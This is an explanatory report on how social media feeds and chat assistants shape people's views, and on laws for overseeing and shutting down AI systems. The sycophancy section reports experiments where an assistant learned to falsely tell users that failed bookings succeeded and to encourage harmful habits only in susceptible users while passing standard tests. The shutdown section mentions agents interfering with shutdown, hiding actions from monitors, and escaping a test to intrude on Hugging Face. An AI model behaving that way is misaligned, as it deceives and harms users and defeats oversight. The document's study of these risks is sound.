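This result is fragile. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes at a 5% threshold. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. In the result's favor, the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, though they shared a control group. The effect also appeared after months of use, and the researchers note that people usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.

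Participants who saw the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The declines were clearest for the ranking that added news and for one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Participants spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X, at least, might be able to make its feed less divisive without reducing the time users spend on it.

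In the 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues assigned people to the platform's own algorithmic or chronological feed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks made people's views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index covering policy and current events. The algorithmic feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. Turning the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation.

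In the best-known recent experiments on YouTube, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video platform that looked like the site, used real videos and recommendations, and varied how politically slanted the recommendations were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slant had only limited effects on people's views about policy. This counts against the idea that a few recommendations can quickly radicalise an ordinary viewer. But the exposure was short, and people may behave differently on an unfamiliar site in a study than on their own accounts.

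### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Length | Feelings about the parties | Views on policy or events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | No clear change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
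| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to opponents | Not a main outcome |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | 0.027 SD less polarised | Not a main outcome |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiments could detect effects of about 0.03 SD, so they could easily have missed one as small as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues report. The feeds may have had equally weak influence in both cases, even though one team reported "no effect" and the other a "reduction".

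It also matters whether researchers turn an algorithm on or off. In the experiment on X, people kept the accounts they had followed through the algorithm, and their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had spent years with an algorithm, so turning it off may have come too late to undo its influence. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because only about a quarter of the participants on X had been using the chronological feed, and people who seek it out may respond differently to an algorithm. The difference remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match in age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't match them on personality.

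The amount of politics in the feed differed too. In 2020 it made up about 14% of what Facebook users in the Meta experiments saw, and about 5% on Instagram. Facebook had also reduced partisan content before the election, including for the control groups. Piccardi and colleagues included only people whose feeds contained some politics. It averaged 32% of what those people saw, so removing hostile posts changes much more of their feeds.

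Finally, switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook users who were switched saw fewer insults but more untrustworthy content. An experiment that moves only hostile posts avoids this problem, so it is a better test of whether ranking can affect attitudes, while the Meta experiments are more useful for estimating what would happen if users chose the chronological feed already available to them.

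### Performative power

A platform's influence is easier to measure when the outcome is a click. Performative power is how far a platform can change what people do by changing its algorithm. If $z(u)$ is what person $u$ does now, and $z_f(u)$ is what she would do after the platform made change $f$, the platform's performative power over $n$ people is

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\,|z_f(u) - z(u)|\,\big]$$

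The maximum covers every change the platform could make, and nobody can test them all. But *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that $P$ is at least as large as the average effect of any single change. An experiment that moves items up and down a page therefore gives a lower bound on $P$, as long as one person's behaviour doesn't affect another's.

In 2024, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt measured how ranking affects clicks in web search, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged results. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by about 42% on average, even though the page was no less relevant. Losing that many clicks could put a company that depends on search out of business.

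Clicks on search results are easy to move, because people often take the first link that looks good enough. Their votes would presumably be harder to change, but the same reasoning applies to attitudes. If $z$ is a user's warmth towards the other party, the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that X could shift it by about two degrees in a week among users like their participants. The Meta experiments, by contrast, can't put an upper limit on Facebook's power, because they tested only a few changes, and a company that wanted to influence people would look for the most effective one.

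Performative power measures what a platform could do, not what it does or intends to do. A regulator could use it to decide which companies to watch, but would still need evidence about the rankings those companies actually use.

### Buttons and chronological feeds

The most familiar control that feeds offer users is a "Not interested" button. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick tested YouTube's version with automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing the button removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average, but had little effect on the recommendations beside each video. In a survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is slightly under half of everyone surveyed.

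The Mozilla Foundation found a much smaller effect among more than 20,000 volunteers in 2022. Compared with doing nothing, pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Mozilla's result is probably closer to what most people experience, because a real user may have years of viewing history and press the button once, while the automated accounts had short histories and pressed it repeatedly. The result from the automated accounts shows what a very persistent user could achieve.

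Part of the problem is that people rarely use these buttons. If someone watches 200 clips a day and presses "Not interested" once a week, the system gets 1,400 observations of her watching for each explicit objection. Her viewing will outweigh the objection unless the developers make the objection count for much more. The button also helps only with posts she recognises as unwanted, so it would have been little use to someone in the experiment on hostile posts who hadn't noticed that her feed had changed.

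A chronological feed gives a user back more control because it doesn't rank posts by a prediction of what will hold her attention. By offering one, the largest platforms can meet their duty under EU law to provide recommendations that don't rely on profiling. In the experiment on X, where all participants were active users and the algorithmic feed was the default, 24% were already using the chronological feed. But a chronological feed doesn't let her control what her contacts post, and on Facebook and Instagram it brought more untrustworthy content. It also keeps the accounts she followed because the algorithm recommended them, so she regains control over the order of posts but doesn't get her earlier feed back.

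### Feeds that people design

Users who design their own feeds can specify what they want to see as well as what they don't. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), most existing tools help people remove content, but the social network Bluesky lets outside developers offer their own feeds. Bluesky users can build a feed from topics, keywords, authors and emotional tone with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze.

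Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Pilot*, built a Bluesky tool that combines instructions in ordinary language with rules and buttons on individual posts. Ten people compared three versions of it. They used broad instructions to set a direction, buttons on posts to refine the results, and filters to remove content. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. It mattered more whether people could check what an instruction had done and fix any mistakes. Someone who asks for "less outrage" can't tell whether the system removed the insults or all criticism of the government unless she can see which posts disappeared.

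Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders in place of the usual on/off switches. Users could make the feed rely less on their viewing behaviour and more on topics they had chosen, or give more weight to recent activity. A diary showed them how their searches and skipped videos had changed their recommendations. Participants said that such features helped them understand the system and influence it. The study shows what people want from controls, but it could not test how the controls would change a feed because the mock-up had no working recommender.

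Neither study was large or long enough to show how many people would keep using such tools or whether their attitudes would change. The phone-limit experiment gives some reason for optimism, but designing a feed is harder than setting a time limit, which takes a few seconds. People have to know what they want to see and keep checking that they get it. A fair test would offer such a tool to thousands of ordinary users and ask them months later whether they still used it and whether their feeds matched what they had asked for.

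## Chat assistants and their users' own judgement

A chat assistant writes its own replies and can fit each one to what the user has just told it, whereas a feed chooses among things other people have posted. People also ask assistants what to think and what to do, which gives the assistants' developers more influence over users' judgement than the developers of most feeds have.

### Training on approval

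Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to give better answers. Much of this second stage relies on people's ratings. They usually train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will rate highly, and use its predictions as the reward when training the language model. Some also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click, which cost nothing to collect.

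A rating shows that someone liked an answer, but not why. Suppose a man asks whether his plan for a restaurant is sound. If users give praise a thumbs-up 80% of the time and honest criticism 60%, training will favour praise, even if the criticism would have saved him from bankruptcy. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

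An assistant can earn even more approval by treating users differently. For example, if 2% of users approve when it encourages a bad habit and most of the others disapprove, it can encourage the habit only in that 2%.

| What the assistant does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
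| Encourages only the 2% | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

These invented figures illustrate why targeting is hard to detect. A company that tracks average approval would see it rise by 1.2 points and might conclude that its product had improved.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this behaviour in simulations. They took a small safety-trained model and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded this. Even when only 2% of users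 were susceptible, it learned to do this with them while behaving properly with the rest.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to training or having another model filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

These experiments show what behaviour such training can produce, but not how often real users would reward that behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They also wrote background details implying that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent, which may have made those users easier to identify than real susceptible users.

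### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it and none of the release checks tested for sycophancy.

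Users' approval had thus helped both to train the model and to justify its release. If users tend to approve of flattery, a trial that measures their approval will favour it too. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over it, even when users' ratings look good. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it gives no figures in its summary of the research described below.

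### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how an assistant may affect its users' judgement. Its four researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Some researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose a woman is unhappy with her partner. The assistant might confirm her mistaken suspicion that he is lying. It might tell her to put self-protection before reconciliation, although she cares more about reconciliation. Or it might write a harsh message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

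A transcript seldom reveals what someone values or does next, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these results. One Claude model first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a mild case might be leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected, while a severe one might be confirming a delusion about a government plot. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

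| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Inauthentic value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day involving beliefs, not counting other kinds. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development. They were also more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it, or treating it as an authority.

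The assistant seldom started the problem. In most cases involving beliefs, users sought confirmation of what they already thought, the assistant gave it, and the users built on the answer. The assistant agreed with users in this way more often than it invented facts. In cases involving values, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and the assistant gave firm verdicts on their partners and relatives. In cases involving actions, users often asked for complete messages or plans and appeared to use them as written.

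Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and against their own values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no such signs for value judgements. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote that the words weren't really theirs. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

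The ratings are less certain than the table suggests. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater that marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate matters. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases in the table. The researchers say their method doesn't provide precise estimates.

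Another limit is that a high rating for potential doesn't mean the user was harmed. The scale counts someone who hands over many decisions as a severe case for actions, even if she is happy with every decision. The study also covers only single conversations with one company's assistant, so it can't show how a user changes over months or whether other assistants do better.

### Why users approve

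To look for trends, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise continued for several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within personal topics. The sample may also have changed, either because different people started leaving ratings or because assistants made fewer simple mistakes for users to complain about.

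For all three kinds of potential, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or on value judgements that weren't their own. The way the researchers identified these cases partly explains the drop, because they counted expressions of regret among the signs. Approval stayed above average when users had acted on distorted beliefs. Users who still believe a false story have no reason to rate the assistant poorly for confirming it.

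Training on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This selection didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. So the model was safer than raw approval appears to be, but it didn't correct the problem.

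Most of this influence is open in the sense that the user asks for a verdict and knows she is getting one. But if training has made the assistant more likely to agree with her, she may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. The influence can then become covert steering, because the slant is hidden from her.

### Persuasion in plain view

An assistant can also influence people by arguing with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points relative to a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive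 than a 200-word message it had written.

Facts and evidence made more difference than psychological technique. Telling a model to use them moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be persuasive. Giving it information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that an earlier study found a significant benefit from tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles, so the effect of personalisation isn't settled. But it seems to add much less to a political argument than it did in the invented example of the food delivery app.

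The most persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, since telling another model to make things up didn't significantly increase its persuasiveness. A model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong.

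*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuaded a total of 6,923 people in four experiments. The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
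|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They caught up only when the researchers also held the system to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

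In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another topic, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. People outside a paid study may also have less patience for long political arguments with a chatbot. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change anyone's politics substantially, though an assistant that someone consults every day has many more chances to influence them.

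Participants could read every argument but couldn't necessarily judge it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. An overseer has the same problem when an agent defends its plan with 37 claims and she has time to check three. She could ask for fewer claims or have someone else check them.

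Disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade seems to make it less persuasive, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Fact-checking rated 95.7% of that chatbot's claims as accurate, so the disclosure must also have made people less receptive to mostly true arguments. In earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, telling people only that an AI system wrote a message did not make the message less persuasive. An "AI-generated" label may therefore protect people less than one that states what the system is trying to achieve.

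### Slanted suggestions

Writing assistants can change people's opinions without arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their text. Its slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

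Two larger experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested whether people notice when biased autocomplete suggestions influence them. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, yet most were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. According to Scientific American, the shift appeared even among people who used none of the suggested text. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others afterwards reduced the shift.

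*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such tools, offers one explanation. Writers stop retrieving ideas from memory and start evaluating and developing the ones on the screen. Someone writing about the death penalty might have thought first of a wrongful conviction she once read about. If a suggestion about deterrence appears before she thinks of it, she may spend her effort on whether deterrence works. Even if she rejects the suggestion, she may never recall the wrongful conviction.

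This may also explain why disclosure helped with the chatbot and failed here. Someone who knows that a chatbot wants to persuade her can discount its arguments, but a warning about slanted suggestions doesn't bring back the ideas those suggestions displaced. The experiments used different tasks and warnings, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, turning suggestions off until the first draft is finished should work better than a warning.

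This is the clearest case of covert steering in the research on assistants. The participants had asked for help with their writing, and most didn't notice that the assistant was also influencing their opinions.

### Dependence

Some people come to rely on an assistant so heavily that losing it distresses them. In the December 2025 sample, about 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence and 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, or worried about running out of messages. In about a quarter of the conversations with at least moderate dependence, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the assistant had replaced such support or whether lonely people had turned to it because they had none.

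Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, have a stronger incentive to foster dependence because they sell conversation. Suppose a developer trains such an app by rewarding it for how long people stay. When a user writes that she is going to bed, a reply that makes her feel guilty for leaving earns more reward than a simple goodnight if it keeps her talking for ten more minutes. It also interferes with her simplest way of stopping the system. One study that Sharma and colleagues cite identified six classes of harmful behaviour in conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. People choose which conversations to post, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is.

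People can become dependent on an AI assistant without using a companion app. Another study they cite found that some people who now treat an assistant as a partner had first used it for practical tasks. In a third, sycophantic replies about real quarrels made people less willing to resolve them, which could leave someone with fewer friends to consult and more reason to return to the assistant.

When people hand a task to an assistant, they may also hand over the thinking it required. Programmers who used an assistant in Anthropic's coding experiment later did worse on questions about diagnosing errors, and writers who react to suggestions do less of the work of finding ideas. These studies covered single tasks, so they don't show that people become worse at thinking in general. But if users stop forming their own view first, they have nothing to compare the assistant's answer with.

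### Benchmarks for human agency

Developers could test for some of these problems before release. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the simulated users' questions and grade the answers.

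The assistants gave low to moderate support for agency, and neither greater capability nor better instruction-following consistently improved it. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. A single overall score would hide that weakness, which matters most to someone who asks the assistant for moral advice.

Such tests also depend on how replies are graded. When Sharma and colleagues reviewed their own automatic grader, they found that it sometimes graded identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training a model to pass such a test might produce more of these phrases without changing the advice. Benchmarks also score only the replies, so they can't show whether real users make better decisions.

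### When advice helps people decide for themselves

An assistant can also give people more control over their lives. A tenant who can't understand an eviction notice has few real choices until someone explains it. An assistant can help by accurately telling her that she has 14 days to object and drafting the letter. It can also help a patient learn what to ask his surgeon. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasive AI systems could leave people better informed, provided that what they say is accurate and people can absorb it.

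Delegation can also be an exercise of autonomy. A busy woman who lets an assistant plan her meals hasn't lost control of her life if she would endorse the arrangement on reflection and can end it. People have long handed decisions to accountants, doctors and spouses. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and say that neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself, giving the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation.

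This is a good reason not to treat every conversation with disempowerment potential as harmful. It also means that the number of decisions someone delegates can't show whether she is in control. Her approval can't show it either, because people approved of conversations that had apparently misled them. Regret is better evidence. The people who sent Claude's messages and then disowned them had chosen to delegate, but the result wasn't what they valued. These cases are a tiny share of conversations, though, and people who were pleased with such a message had less reason to come back and mention it.

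Well-being is another possible test. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI systems, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. In one, people readily followed the personal advice they received. These results weaken the claim that following such advice generally improves people's lives, but they don't rule out benefits like the tenant's, which depend on a particular problem and may not show up in an average.

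The defence of delegation is weakest for the slanted writing suggestions. The woman with the meal planner knows what she has handed over and can take it back, but most people in the writing experiments didn't know that anything had influenced their opinions, so they had no decision to endorse or reverse.

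## What the law requires

European Union law already restricts some forms of covert steering, but the EU's main rule on overseeing and stopping AI systems will not apply until December 2027. The United States and Britain have no dedicated law that lets officials order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, although politicians in both countries have proposed one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems.

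| Status in December 2026 | Rules |
|---|---|
| In force | The EU's limits on solely automated decisions, its ban on harmful manipulation by AI systems, and its rules on feeds and deceptive design |
| Adopted, but not yet applicable | The AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Proposed or planned | Shutdown powers in the US Congress, California and the UK; the EU's Digital Fairness Act; a treaty on autonomous weapons |

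### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
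- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A private employer's hiring tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 will be covered only if its design later changes significantly.

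Article 14's reference to a safe state is a strength, because halting a system abruptly can also do harm. But the article leaves open what evidence justifies a stop and when the system may start again. People may also fail to use a stop button that works, as in a case Perez describes. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button nearby, and he died ten days later. Anyone there was allowed to press the button, whereas an office clerk who suspects a fault in her employer's software may not even be sure she is allowed to stop it.

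Article 14 also doesn't require evidence that review reduces errors. The reviewer in the hypothetical benefits office, who introduced more errors than she corrected, could meet every requirement on the list.

General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, mostly fall outside Article 14 unless someone puts them to a high-risk use. The AI Act has separate rules for them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine one that refuses. This power covers what companies offer on the European market, so it is poorly suited to halting an experiment on a developer's own computers.

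### When a decision counts as automated

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

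Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Courts applying it have looked at what employees contribute to a decision, so having someone click "approve" may not be enough to avoid it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their part was more than symbolic.

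Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the borrower couldn't effectively challenge either company, because the bank usually can't explain the score. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

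These rulings deal well with the clerk who approves everything, but not with a reviewer who intervenes often and badly. Article 22 protects a person's chance to have a human consider her case, though it can't ensure that the human decides well. The American bail judges overrode their tool often enough that a European court would probably not call such decisions solely automated, yet most of the judges did worse than the tool.

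### Powers to order a shutdown

The US government has already forced a leading AI model offline without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Perez reports that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

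The best-developed proposal for such a process is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. The text its sponsor dated 13 July would cover a system if the computing used to develop it cost more than $100 million, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a company's first model during its first year on sale, although the Department of Homeland Security could revise the definitions.

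Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off all users, and suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. Incidents would include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

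A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $20 million penalty is about 15 times a day's income. For one with $50 billion, it is about 15% of a day's income, which might not be much of a deterrent if obeying meant shutting down its main product.

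The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted much of the debate. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion at Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's test. The intrusion also involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others.

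The exemption may instead have ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only what happens inside the test environment and by covering unreleased models. Even then, an order could not have ended the intrusion, because Hugging Face had stopped it before anyone knew whose agents they were.

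Supporters say the bill fills a gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Perez's research gives some support to this part of the bill. He had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system. When a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly the technical means in cases involving agents, and legal or institutional authority in cases of informational or economic harm. If the classification is right, a duty to build and maintain the means of stopping agents will do more than a power to give orders.

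The main practical objection is that businesses would lose services they depend on, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill partly addresses this by directing officials to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. A more serious omission is that the bill doesn't specify when an order must end, because an official who fears blame for the next incident has little reason to lift one.

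Other proposals give the decision to different people.

| Proposal | Who decides to stop | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After an incident | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer chooses | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent danger that the developer can't or won't contain | Governor seeking legislation |
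| UK amendments | A government minister | An emergency involving an AI system | Rejected by the government |

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection defeats, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy replied that another study would cause delay. Paul's worry is a good reason to limit the duty to very large systems, as the House bill does. Kennedy's approach keeps the government from abusing the switch, but it relies on companies to stop their own products, which may be against their commercial interest.

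In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which started a review of the state's AI safety laws. The order itself didn't require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024. The review's report, published in November, recommends giving state officials the power to order an immediate shutdown. Saxena reports that Newsom has had legislation drafted and wants it passed before he leaves office (*California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

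California's plan has safeguards that the federal bill lacks. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence, would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and would lift the order once the danger passed. They could act before any harm occurred, but a developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Still, a state order could interrupt a service used worldwide, and developers might face conflicting rules from 50 states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, would bar states from adding new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting.

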